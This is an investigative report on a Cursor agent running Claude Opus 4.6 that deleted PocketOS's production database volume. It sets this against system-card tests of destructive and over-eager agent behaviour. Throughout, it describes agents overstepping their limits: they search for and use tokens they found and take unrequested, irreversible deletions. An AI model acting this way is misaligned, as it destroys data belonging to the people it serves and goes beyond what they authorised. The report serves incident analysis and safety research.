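# How a Cursor agent went from a staging credential error to deleting PocketOS's production volume

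## The incident, the companies involved and the sources for it

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that sells software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the language model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it hit a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The command deleted the live volume, including three months of reservations. Railway recovered the data two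 days later.

### The companies

PocketOS's customers run most of their business through its software, including reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Some had subscribed for five years and, Crane writes, could not operate without it. PocketOS rents its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud platform whose founder and chief executive is Jake Cooper.

Cursor is a code editor that includes an AI agent. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, identifies its developer as the US firm Anysphere. Cursor's users can choose among several models, and PocketOS was using Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. Crane stresses that the agent was not running on a cheap model or one that Cursor had picked automatically, and argues that no vendor can therefore reply that PocketOS should have bought a better one.

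### What the terms mean

A coding agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call web services to complete a programming task, while a chatbot answers in text. These abilities make the agent more useful but also make a bad guess more damaging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains to general readers that an agent with access to live systems can act on its mistake before anyone has read it.

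Software companies usually keep more than one copy of their system, and engineers call each copy an environment. Production is the copy customers use. Staging is where developers test changes first, so a mistake there should do little harm. PocketOS's agent was working on a task in staging.

A credential, such as a password or a key, proves that a program may use a service. A mismatch means that the program presented a different credential from the one the service required. Mismatches are a common, minor problem in software work. Crane does not specify which credential failed or what rejected it.

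A volume is persistent storage on a cloud platform, roughly like an external disk attached to a rented server. A database keeps its files on a volume, so deleting the volume deletes those files, whatever state the database program is in.

An API is the set of commands that one program can send to another. Railway has a dashboard for people and an API for programs, and either can be used to delete a volume. To use the API, a program needs an API token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it send commands as the account that created it. Railway's servers check the token but cannot detect whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent it.

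Crane published the command that deleted the volume, with the token and most of the volume's ID removed. It uses curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API the token and the instruction `volumeDelete`, followed by the volume's ID. The command doesn't contain the word "production" or "staging", so someone reading it before it ran would have had to look up the ID to tell which environment it would affect.

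### The timeline

Most of the dates after the first weekend come from Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway's own account is *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, one of its engineers.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume. Within ten minutes Crane alerts Cooper and a second Railway employee, publicly, on X. | Crane |
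| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms open with no record of recent bookings. PocketOS falls back on a three-month-old backup. Crane publishes the long post and reports that, more than 30 hours on, Railway still cannot say whether it can recover the data. | Crane |
| Sunday 26 April, evening | Railway restores the data. Crane announces it on X. | Leib |
| Monday 27 April | Cooper writes on X that Railway has been building a product called Guardrails. | Leib |
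| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes Abdelwahab's post. Crane gives ABC News an interview. | Leib |
| Wednesday 29 April | Cooper gives ABC News a statement on the cause and the recovery. | Leib |

On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

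How fast Railway reacted depends on when you start counting. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's Sunday post, which passes on a direct message from Cooper that the data was back. Crane then told ABC News that Cooper had restored it "within 30 minutes", and Cooper gives the same figure. But that figure counts from when the two got in touch, about two days after the deletion. It is also unclear when Cooper first knew. Crane's Saturday post quotes Cooper's reply to the original alert ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") without saying when it was sent, and later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly at all. Perhaps Crane did not count a one-line reply as a response.

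The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. Crane also wrote on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". Leib mistakenly calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident".

The nine seconds cited in nearly every headline seem to cover only the deletion call. Crane writes of "a 9-second API call" and doesn't say how long the agent had been working before it.

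### The order of the steps

According to Crane, the agent encountered the credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It then looked for a token "to execute the deletion", found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent the command.

Many retellings put the agent's search before its decision to delete. In eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, the agent encounters the credential mismatch, looks for a workaround and comes across the token. Abdelwahab also starts with the agent finding the token on the user's machine and using it to call `volumeDelete`. Abdelwahab may not have meant to describe the order of events, since a later passage says the agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something else.

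The order of events affects what kind of failure this was. If Crane is right, the agent planned to delete a volume and then looked for a token that would let it. In the other version, the agent found a powerful token during ordinary troubleshooting, and deletion became one of the things it could try. Keeping the token off the disk would have helped in either case, but in Crane's version the agent would still have had a plan to delete a volume and a tendency to search for credentials.

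The order of events is based only on Crane's account. Crane presumably took it from the session log, which records what the agent read, wrote and ran, but doesn't quote the log in the post. The passages Crane published from the agent's written explanation don't mention the token, so they can't confirm the order. Railway's servers received the deletion request but would have had no record of the agent's search through local files. This report uses Crane's version because nobody else who has spoken publicly was in a position to watch the session.

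### What each source was in a position to know

Crane was closest to the events. Crane had created the token for an unrelated purpose, adding and removing web domains, and could read both the agent's session and the project rules, the standing written instructions that PocketOS gave the agent. Crane knew less about Railway's systems, and the Saturday post contains a large but understandable mistake about them. Crane believed the recent backups were gone for good, but Railway had copies elsewhere. Crane also had an interest in where the blame fell. In the post, Crane argues that Cursor and Railway failed PocketOS and mentions that the company had "contacted legal counsel". Railway's account nevertheless agrees with Crane's on the basic events.

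Crane has since added to the account in emails to the technology site The Register, in the ABC News interview and in replies on X. In one reply on X, reported by Information Age, he told critics who thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Cooper's statement to ABC News described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Both men are referring to the same token in the same file, but they disagree about whether leaving it where an agent can read it amounts to granting access.

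Landymore, writing for Futurism, observed that Crane's account leans heavily on the AI's own report. That is fair about the agent's reasons, but less so about the rest. Only the agent's written explanation supports the idea that it mistook the volume for a staging one. Crane may also have borrowed the word "fix" when narrating the decision, since the agent's text puts it in quotation marks too. Crane's claims about the command, the origin of the token and the loss of the data do not depend on anything the agent wrote.

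Abdelwahab's post confirms that the request carried a valid token, that the token had access to the whole account, that the volume was a production volume and that the API ran the deletion immediately. These are the best-supported facts in the case, because Railway could check its own servers and some of the facts reflect badly on the company. The post is weaker evidence for what happened before the request reached the API. The command it prints is the same shortened line that Crane had posted, including the cut-off ID, so it is a quotation and adds no evidence. The post also explains how the agent interpreted its task, but that happened on PocketOS's side, and the post cites no log for it. Railway was also defending a product, and much of the post recommends the company's newer tools for AI agents as the safer route.

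After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons, and it wrote an explanation that Crane, and then the press, called a confession. This explanation is the only source for the claim that the agent guessed the deletion would stay within staging. It is a language model's answer to a question about its own past behaviour, not a record of that behaviour.

A better source is the interview Crane gave in May to Sean Regan, an employee of the business software company ServiceNow, at its annual conference in Las Vegas. Crane also shared a screen with Regan and, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, showed the project rules, the file in which the agent found the token, the deletion event in Railway's dashboard and the session log. ServiceNow put the recordings on YouTube. A notice on its user forum, *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, describes one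 of them as a walk through "the actual Cursor session log".

It counts in Crane's favour that a log exists and that Crane was willing to open it on camera. ServiceNow's written version is less useful because it reproduces none of the log. It quotes the agent's explanation and several anonymous commenters, then ends by recommending ServiceNow's own product for controlling agents. Regan reports asking Crane the important question of whether the explanation came from the same session as the deletion or a new one, but leaves the answer to the video. The forum notice lists the agent's steps as discovering API keys, accessing production and deleting a database, but doesn't include when the agent decided on deletion. Nobody appears to have published the session as text.

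### Cursor, Anthropic and the lawyers

No public statement about PocketOS has come to light from Cursor or Anthropic, two of the four companies involved. ABC News asked both for comment, Leib writes, and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet printed a reply. The model's inputs and outputs normally pass through servers that the vendors run, so either company might be able to confirm or correct Crane's sequence of events.

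The available statements from Cursor are about other matters. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. Crane also cites a Cursor team member who, in December 2025, acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode, a setting meant to limit the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. In that case, an agent had deleted files and terminated running processes after a user told it to run nothing. The bug shows that Cursor has had failures of this general kind, but it is not evidence about the PocketOS session, and Crane does not claim that Plan Mode was on.

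The legal threat does not seem to have led to a lawsuit, at least not a public one. By the Tuesday after the deletion, Crane had told ABC News of still being "extremely bullish on AI", and Cooper said that Railway was working with Crane on improvements to the platform. Crane had also promised a separate piece on how responsibility divides between the model and the tools around it, but it does not seem to have appeared. The ServiceNow recordings are the closest thing to a follow-up.

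### Errors in later accounts

The story has been through many hands, and some of the errors it picked up on the way change what it is evidence for.

*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) is probably the worst account of the incident. In it, the agent finds an AWS key (a credential for Amazon's cloud service), uses it to delete the database, then finds and deletes the backups. The credential was actually a Railway token, and the agent did not search for backups. Crane and Railway both describe a single call that deleted the volume and the customer's visible backups together. Smith then explains how a security vendor's product would have flagged the AWS key in time, so the sales argument relies on a key that played no part in the incident. The added search for backups also makes the agent seem intent on destruction, which nothing in the first-hand accounts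 supports.

Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune from the ServiceNow conference, writes that the agent "gained elevated permissions". In security work, that phrase suggests bypassing an access limit, for instance by exploiting a flaw to give an ordinary account administrator rights. Neither Crane nor Railway describes anything like that, and the token already had its full permissions when the agent found it.

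Reporters have also mixed up the companies. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) names Anthropic as Cursor's operator, and Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor. In fact, Anysphere makes Cursor, Anthropic makes the model the agent used, and Railway hosted the data. The distinction matters for working out whose safeguard should have caught the deletion.

Tech.co and the OECD's incident monitor both report a "30-hour outage". The OECD entry is titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Crane had used the figure for the time since the deletion without an answer from Railway about recovery. When Crane wrote it, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps, and the missing data did not return until the next day. The figure is therefore not the length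 of the outage or the time it took to recover the data.

The deletion "reportedly" happened, according to the AI Incident Database. Its entry lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. An automatic classifier put the case under "lack of capability or robustness" and marked the harm as unintentional. The entry is based on three press reports, at least two of which openly retell Crane's post, so it does not independently confirm what the agent did.

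## Why the agent decided to delete a volume

Deleting a volume is an odd response to a failed login, because a volume stores files and has no password. The connection is probably the database, which keeps its files on the volume.

A credential mismatch occurs when a program's copy of a secret, usually read from a settings file, differs from the service's copy. A programmer can correct either copy, or wipe the service and set it up again with the program's copy. A database stores its copy of the password with its other files on the volume, so deleting the volume is a crude way to start again.

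Neither Crane nor Railway has said which credential failed. It might have been a database password, a key for an outside service or a token for Railway itself. Railway may not know, because a failed login between two of PocketOS's own programs would not have gone through Railway's API.

### A login error that deletion would cure

The example below shows a common fault that leads from a wrong password to a deleted volume in a few steps. The example is an inference, because nobody involved has described this fault.

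PostgreSQL is a widely used free database that developers often run as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. The official PostgreSQL container takes the administrator's password from a setting called `POSTGRES_PASSWORD`, but only when it starts with an empty data directory. It then creates the database files and stores a scrambled form of the password in them. On every later start, it finds the existing files, skips this setup and ignores `POSTGRES_PASSWORD`. The container's documentation warns users about this.

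Suppose someone changes the password setting in staging, perhaps while copying a configuration from another environment. The application now sends the new password, but the database still checks for the old one, so the login fails. This is confusing to debug because the settings all match. A developer can fix the login by deleting the volume and starting the container on an empty one, because the setup then runs again and stores the new password, but this also erases the data in the database.

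Deleting a volume is often the quickest fix for a credential error on a laptop that holds only test data, and programmers recommend it to each other. The code and forum posts used to train a language model presumably include this advice many times, mostly in cases where following it did no harm.

The safe repair is just as short. The developer can either put the old password back in the setting or set the new one in the database with PostgreSQL's `ALTER USER` command, which changes one entry and leaves the data alone. The developer can run the command from inside the container, where the official version accepts local connections without a password by default.

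A fault like this would explain why the agent thought of a volume at all, but not its whole decision. Railway's `volumeDelete` removes a volume without creating an empty replacement, so the agent would have needed at least one more step to get staging working again, and nobody has reported that it planned one. Deletion would also have repaired staging only if the volume belonged to staging.

### Over-eager action and honest mistake

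In March 2026, a month before the deletion, Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which briefly classifies the reasons an agent might do something dangerous. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode lets a second model, called a classifier, approve or block the agent's commands in place of the user.

An over-eager agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but "takes initiative beyond what the user would approve". Anthropic's examples are using a credential the agent happened to find and deleting something it judged to be in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic also lists hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. Nothing Crane or Railway has published points to either.

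The decision to delete a volume fits the description of over-eager behaviour. If the agent's written explanation is right, its guess that the deletion would stay within staging was an honest mistake. Even if the volume had belonged to staging, the agent would still have been over-eager, because nobody had asked it to touch that storage. But the guess probably made the decision easier. Engineers delete staging databases fairly casually, so an agent that believed it was dealing with one had less reason to stop.

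Whether an action is over-eager depends on what the user authorised, and the wording of the PocketOS request is not public. "Get staging working again, whatever it takes" would give an agent more freedom than a request to change one setting. Under Anthropic's rule for auto mode, the classifier treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. By that standard, even a loosely worded request would not have authorised deleting a volume.

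People use coding agents to avoid supervising each step, and if an agent asked about everything, its users would soon stop reading the questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. This is a reasonable objection to such a strict rule, but it is much weaker for deletion than for editing a file that the user can restore from version control. Claude Code's auto mode makes roughly that distinction. It allows edits inside the project without a check and sends shell commands and web requests to the classifier.

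Judging authorisation is also hard for a model used only for that task. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real over-eager actions from its employees' sessions, and it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent.

### What Anthropic had seen in Opus 4.6

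Anthropic knew about this tendency in Opus 4.6 before releasing the model, and described it in the *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published with it in February. During internal use, the model once concluded that a process it had started was broken, and shut down all of the user's processes on the system. Another time, it destroyed changes the user had already made in a code repository. Staff also caught it using access tokens it had come across.

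The incident with the processes is the most similar to PocketOS. The model had a narrow problem and chose a fix that removed far more than what it thought was broken.

Anthropic followed up such reports with a new test of more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes or deleting jobs in bulk. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each transcript from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including whether the agent avoided taking destructive or irreversible actions without appropriate caution. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 checked conditions before running commands and warned users when their instructions would cause data loss. Anthropic calls the overall improvement modest.

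That result is less reassuring about PocketOS than it looks, because part of the improvement is in pushing back when a user asks for something dangerous. By Crane's account, no user asked for a deletion, and the agent came up with the idea itself.

Another test in the same card more closely resembles a credential mismatch because it begins with an obstacle. Anthropic gave the model tasks to do through a graphical interface, but altered the environment so that the model could not complete them as intended. Opus 4.6 was more over-eager in this test than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged workarounds. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one using invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that did not exist, it created the repository and the issue.

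Opus 4.6 behaved better than Opus 4.5 in some ways, even on blocked tasks. Anthropic had also put blatant shortcuts in the environments for those tasks, such as credentials that would get the model past a login page, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely to take them. On a set of impossible coding problems, with no instruction against cheating, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5.

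Opus 4.6 is more cautious than its predecessor in ordinary coding work, but that is doubtful when something blocks the task. A credential mismatch had blocked PocketOS's agent while it was coding, so the blocked-task results probably better explain why it didn't stop and report the problem. They don't explain its choice of deletion well, because in the workarounds Anthropic describes, the model mostly invented things and destroyed nothing.

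### Two tests of destructive actions

On 7 April 2026, 17 days before the deletion, Anthropic published two direct tests of destructive behaviour in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered this more capable model only to selected partners.

In the first test, the model takes over a half-finished task in a simulated production system. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short and no human is available to advise. Another model simulates the output of every command, so no real system is at risk. A run fails if the model takes a destructive action beyond what it was authorised to do, or if it is "ineffective", meaning it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%.

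Anthropic shows the older models' results in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unsigned page of notes on the card, lists total failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview figure equals the sum of Anthropic's two figures, which is some evidence that the page's numbers match the chart. It also shows that the totals include runs in which the model merely gave up, so Opus 4.6's rate of destructive actions in this test was at most 8.2%.

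For the second test, Anthropic collected real internal Claude Code sessions in which Opus 4.6 or a version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had each model produce only the next action, a method called resampling. Another model then judged whether that action was destructive. According to the notes, it judged 40–48% of Opus 4.6's actions destructive, compared with 18–25% of Mythos Preview's.

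| Test | What the percentage counts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated production task | Runs with a destructive action, or in which the model gave up too soon | 25.0% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Resampled Claude Code sessions | Next actions judged destructive | not compared | 40–48% | 18–25% |

Most of the gap between the rows comes from where each test starts. Let *p* be the chance that a model does something destructive in a given session. *p* will be close to zero in most sessions and high in a few. A random sample of sessions would estimate the average of *p*. Sessions in which the model has already been destructive are a biased sample, because sessions with a high *p* are more likely to be included. Resampling those sessions estimates the average of *p*², divided by the average of *p*, which is always at least as large as the average of *p*.

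The two can differ widely for the same model. Suppose 98 of every 100 sessions carry no risk and the other two each carry a 50% risk. The random sample would then give an average risk of 1%, and the resampled one would give 50%.

The formula holds strictly only when a model continues its own sessions. As expected, Anthropic has found that models are more destructive when they continue transcripts they produced themselves. It compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on two sets of sessions, one from each model. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both, but the size of the gap differed greatly between the sets.

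The simulated test isn't a random sample of real work either, since Anthropic wrote its scenarios to tempt the model. The test could also understate misbehaviour if a model behaves better when it can tell that a setting is artificial. External testers whose results appear in the Mythos Preview card found that Opus 4.6, when asked, could distinguish real usage data from imitations with 76% accuracy. They were studying a different kind of misbehaviour, so their result shows only that the model might have been able to recognise the simulation.

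In the second row, Opus 4.6 chose a destructive next action less than half the time, even at a point where a model had gone on to do damage. This also matters for PocketOS, because it means the same model in the same position will often do something harmless.

### What makes a model push past an obstacle

Anthropic also examined the internals of an early version of Mythos Preview to find out why it took destructive actions. Its researchers collected examples from real sessions, including one in which the model altered a production database in response to a question about a fault. They write that in these examples the model treats obstacles as "problems to bulldoze through" when it should pause and consult the user.

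Anthropic's researchers found that the model was less likely to do damage when it first wrote out some reasoning. To see what affected this, they used steering, which means artificially strengthening patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular emotions or traits. Strengthening the patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less and destroy more. Strengthening those for frustration, paranoia, caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. The emotional results somewhat surprised Anthropic, which suspects that the positive patterns make the model act at once, while the negative ones make it stop and think.

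Training seems to matter too. The researchers gave truncated transcripts of misbehaviour to the model before and after the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The finished assistant was over-eager more often but took destructive actions modestly less often. The team traced some of the bad behaviour to training examples that had directly reinforced it, but could not find a general mechanism.

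These experiments used a different model from the one at PocketOS, so they offer only a plausible mechanism. On this account, the agent met an obstacle, tried a familiar way around it and didn't deliberate long enough to notice the risk. Anyone with the session log could partly check this by seeing how much the agent wrote between the failed login and the deletion.

### Later models

The models Anthropic has released since April have not improved steadily on this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that reckless and destructive actions were "significantly reduced" compared with the two previous Opus models, including Opus 4.6. Milder cases still turned up in internal use, and early users complained that the model deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it.

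In June the trend reversed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards; Fable 5 is the one on general release. Anthropic repeated the resampling test, this time letting each model take up to eight actions in a simulated copy of the original session. It used starting points from several Mythos and Opus models to even out the bias described above. Mythos 5 was about as destructive as Mythos Preview, and both were more destructive than Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 did damage, the effects tended to be wider. For instance, it might change a shared database where another model changed only local code.

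The June results are average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, so they can't be compared directly with the April percentages. They do complicate Crane's argument that PocketOS was already using the best model available, because they suggest that a more capable model is not always more careful. Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained, did worse on this measure than Opus 4.8.

According to the June card, Anthropic also flagged destructive behaviour in 1–2% of sessions in ordinary use. The company calls that rare, and it is for a single session, but a team running 50 sessions a day at that rate would see a flagged one every day or two. Many of those would be minor, since the behaviour Anthropic looked for ranged from skipping an automatic check on a code change to altering a production database.

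The next two cards have no section on destructive actions. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the company's best results so far on its automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests another in many staged situations. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more misbehaviour overall than in Opus 5, but found the new model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints.

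Both cards report attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 1–2% figure, because a completion is a single model response and a session contains many. It also covers actions such as evading a safety classifier or a network block, and deleting a volume with a valid token would involve neither.

### From averages to one session

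These tests make Crane's account more believable. In them, the model PocketOS used sometimes responded to small obstacles with drastic steps that nobody had requested, and its developer had published this finding two months before the deletion. The model could have deleted the volume that afternoon without any unusual malfunction.

The test results don't show how likely the agent was to delete PocketOS's volume. That depended on the request, the project rules, what the agent had already read and how Cursor presented its tools, while the tests used other tasks, mostly in Claude Code or in simulations. Except in the external testing, Anthropic's own staff and models also developed and graded the tests. This matters less for the comparison between two Claude models than for the absolute rates.

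*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the Mythos Preview card's argument that more capable models can pose a greater risk even if they misbehave less often, because people give them more freedom and check their work less. For example, an agent that fails half as often but runs four times as many unattended tasks will cause twice as many failures.

Anthropic's resampling method could show whether the PocketOS session made deletion likely. Someone with the session log could cut it off just before the agent settled on deletion, simulate the tools and run Opus 4.6 from that point a hundred times. If it chose to delete a volume in 60 of those runs, something in the session made that choice likely, and a developer could change one element at a time to find out what. If it did so in only two, the deletion was mostly bad luck. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

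## How the agent found a Railway token and what that token allowed

To delete a volume, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. By Crane's account, it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the staging task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which people reach a service, through Railway's command-line tool (CLI), a program that developers control by typing commands. This is a small job. In Railway's documentation, the example command `railway domain example.com` adds an address to a service and prints the settings that the address's owner then has to make.

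### How a coding agent comes across secrets

A coding agent usually runs under the account of the developer who started it, so the operating system lets it read any file that developer can read, including settings files, scripts and notes. Developers often keep secrets in a settings file called `.env` and configure version control to ignore it. This keeps the secrets out of the shared code, but the file stays on the developer's disk, where the agent can open it.

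The agent may have found the token by running a text search or by opening files one at a time. Crane's post doesn't specify which. A single `grep` command can search every file in a small project in about a second and print each line containing the word "token".

A Railway token is hard to recognise by sight. In *Token for GitHub Action*, a thread on Railway's user forum, martin-carlsson describes one as a 36-character string, which is also the length of Railway's project IDs. The agent presumably identified the token from something near it, such as a setting named `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN`. If the file also recorded that the token was for domains, the agent had a reason not to use it. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's describes the file's contents.

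The accounts also differ on where the file was. Abdelwahab says the token was on the user's machine and later mentions "a token sitting in a config file". The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software gone wrong, assumes that PocketOS had put it in source control, the shared history of the company's code, but neither Crane nor Railway has said so. Storing the token there would have been a worse mistake, because everyone with a copy of the code would also have had the token, but the agent could have read it in either place.

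Opening files that hold secrets was arguably part of the task, because fixing a credential mismatch requires comparing the two copies of the secret. The agent had no such reason to use a token that someone had created for another job.

### Earlier cases of Opus 4.6 using found tokens

Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 described two such cases, both from internal use before release. In one, a user asked the model to make a pull request, a proposal to merge a code change, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for and used a GitHub access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

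In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on. It then used curl to question a Slack bot that answers from the knowledge base, which posted the question in a public channel from the user's account. Anthropic notes that it had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

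The Slack incident happened in almost the same way as the one at PocketOS, down to the use of curl. The GitHub case is worse in one respect, because the model knowingly acted as someone else, while the token at PocketOS came from the company the agent was working for. But in both the Slack and GitHub cases, the model destroyed nothing and was trying to finish what the user had asked for, while PocketOS's agent used its token for a deletion that nobody had requested.

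During internal testing, Anthropic had another model review about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code. The review found occasional incidents of "aggressively acquiring authentication tokens", and cases where the model used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. The card is therefore good evidence that the model had this habit, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it occurred.

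The internal incident log that Anthropic used when designing Claude Code's auto mode contains an even closer match to the search. After hitting an authentication error partway through a task, an agent began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) for other API tokens it could use, without asking for permission. Anthropic calls this "credential exploration" and doesn't name the model. Auto mode is meant to block it because the tokens an agent finds might be intended for a different task, as PocketOS's was.

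The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode may not catch the search that turns up a token. Auto mode lets an agent read files and search text with its built-in tools without review, because reading changes nothing. If an agent found a token this way, the classifier would first review its actions when it tried to use the token in a command. PocketOS was using Cursor, so Claude Code's classifier reviewed neither step.

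### What Railway checked

The command that Crane published includes the token in a line that begins `Authorization: Bearer`. Railway's servers look up the token, work out which account or project it covers, then run or refuse the command. The request doesn't include the token's intended purpose, so the servers couldn't detect that the agent was using a token meant for domains to delete a volume.

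Abdelwahab compares the agent's request to one from a CI job, a program that tests and releases new code automatically. Companies give these programs tokens so that they can work without a person present. An agent that finds one of these tokens can also act without a person present, but nobody has reviewed what it is about to do, whereas a developer would normally have reviewed a release script.

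Railway groups a customer's systems at three levels. A workspace belongs to a person or a team and contains projects. A project usually holds one application with its databases, and each project has environments such as staging and production. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of API access, which cover different parts of this structure. The fourth, OAuth, is a widely used standard that lets a user approve an outside program in the browser without copying a token.

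| Kind of access | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume during a staging task? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can use, in every workspace | Yes. Railway says the agent used one of these. |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if it was for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Yes, if it was for production. By Railway's documentation, no if it was for staging. |
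| OAuth | Workspaces or projects that the user selects, at a chosen level of access | Probably only with administrator access |

In another forum thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told brezzy1337 that a program connected through OAuth needs administrator-level permission to delete a service, but that ordinary API tokens skip this check entirely. Deleting a volume through OAuth presumably needs the same permission.

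Crane's published command gives limited support to Railway's claim about the type of token. According to Railway's current developer guide, *Public API*, project tokens go in the `Project-Access-Token` header, while account and workspace tokens go in the `Authorization` header, which the agent used. A project token would probably have failed in that command. The command doesn't show whether the token was an account token or a workspace token. Railway's documentation is also not entirely consistent, because its guide for AI agents lists all three types but shows only the `Authorization` header. Still, Railway could look up the token in its own records, and Crane has not disputed its claim.

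An account token permits any action its owner could take, so the agent could have done much more than delete one volume. Railway's developer guide explains how to delete whole projects, change settings and reset database passwords through the same API. Changing settings and resetting passwords are also less destructive ways to repair a credential mismatch. If the failed credential was a database password, the agent might have been able to fix the login with the same token, without losing any data.

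### Whether every token was all-powerful

Crane writes that Railway's tokens "are not scoped by operation, by environment, or by resource", and that "every token is effectively root". Root is the unrestricted account on Unix computers. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", but that the process of creating a token didn't make it obvious which scope to pick.

Crane is right that Railway's API tokens don't limit which operations the holder can perform, and that matters more here than Crane's mistake about environments and resources. Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment.

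The Daily WTF tested this by signing up for Railway and creating a project token. Railway's site did not warn what the token could do or offer a way to limit it. A token's scope depended only on which page the user had started from. Even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment, so one created to change domain settings in production could also delete production's volumes.

*Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a September 2026 complaint by 0xsikipon, confirms that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes, but reports that they can't rename them. The rename command includes the volume's ID but not its environment, so Railway can't check the token against an environment and refuses the request. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume also included only an ID, so Railway must find the environment some other way when it handles deletions. Nobody appears to have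 published a test of whether a staging token really fails on a production volume.

The right scope probably wouldn't have saved PocketOS's data if the domains belonged to the live system. Crane has said only that the token was for "our services", but custom domains matter most in production, where customers use them. The narrowest token for that job would have been a project token for production, and an agent that found it and sent it correctly could have deleted the same volume. The narrower scope would still have protected Crane's other projects and workspaces, though PocketOS didn't lose those.

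*AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026), a post on a personal blog, suggests that PocketOS replace the token with a workspace token or a project token limited to staging. A workspace token would not have helped, because it also covers production. A staging token would probably have stopped the deletion, but it couldn't have managed live domains. The post also points out that GitHub's tokens offer finer limits than Railway's. A GitHub user can create a token that can only read one repository's code. The Railway equivalent would be a token that can only add and remove domains, and the agent's command would have failed with it.

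### Why Crane ended up with the broadest token

Abdelwahab writes that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the work required. According to *Use the Public API*, an earlier version of Railway's guide for developers, users created tokens on the account settings page. By default, a token had access to all of the user's resources, and the user had to choose a team from a menu to get a narrower one.

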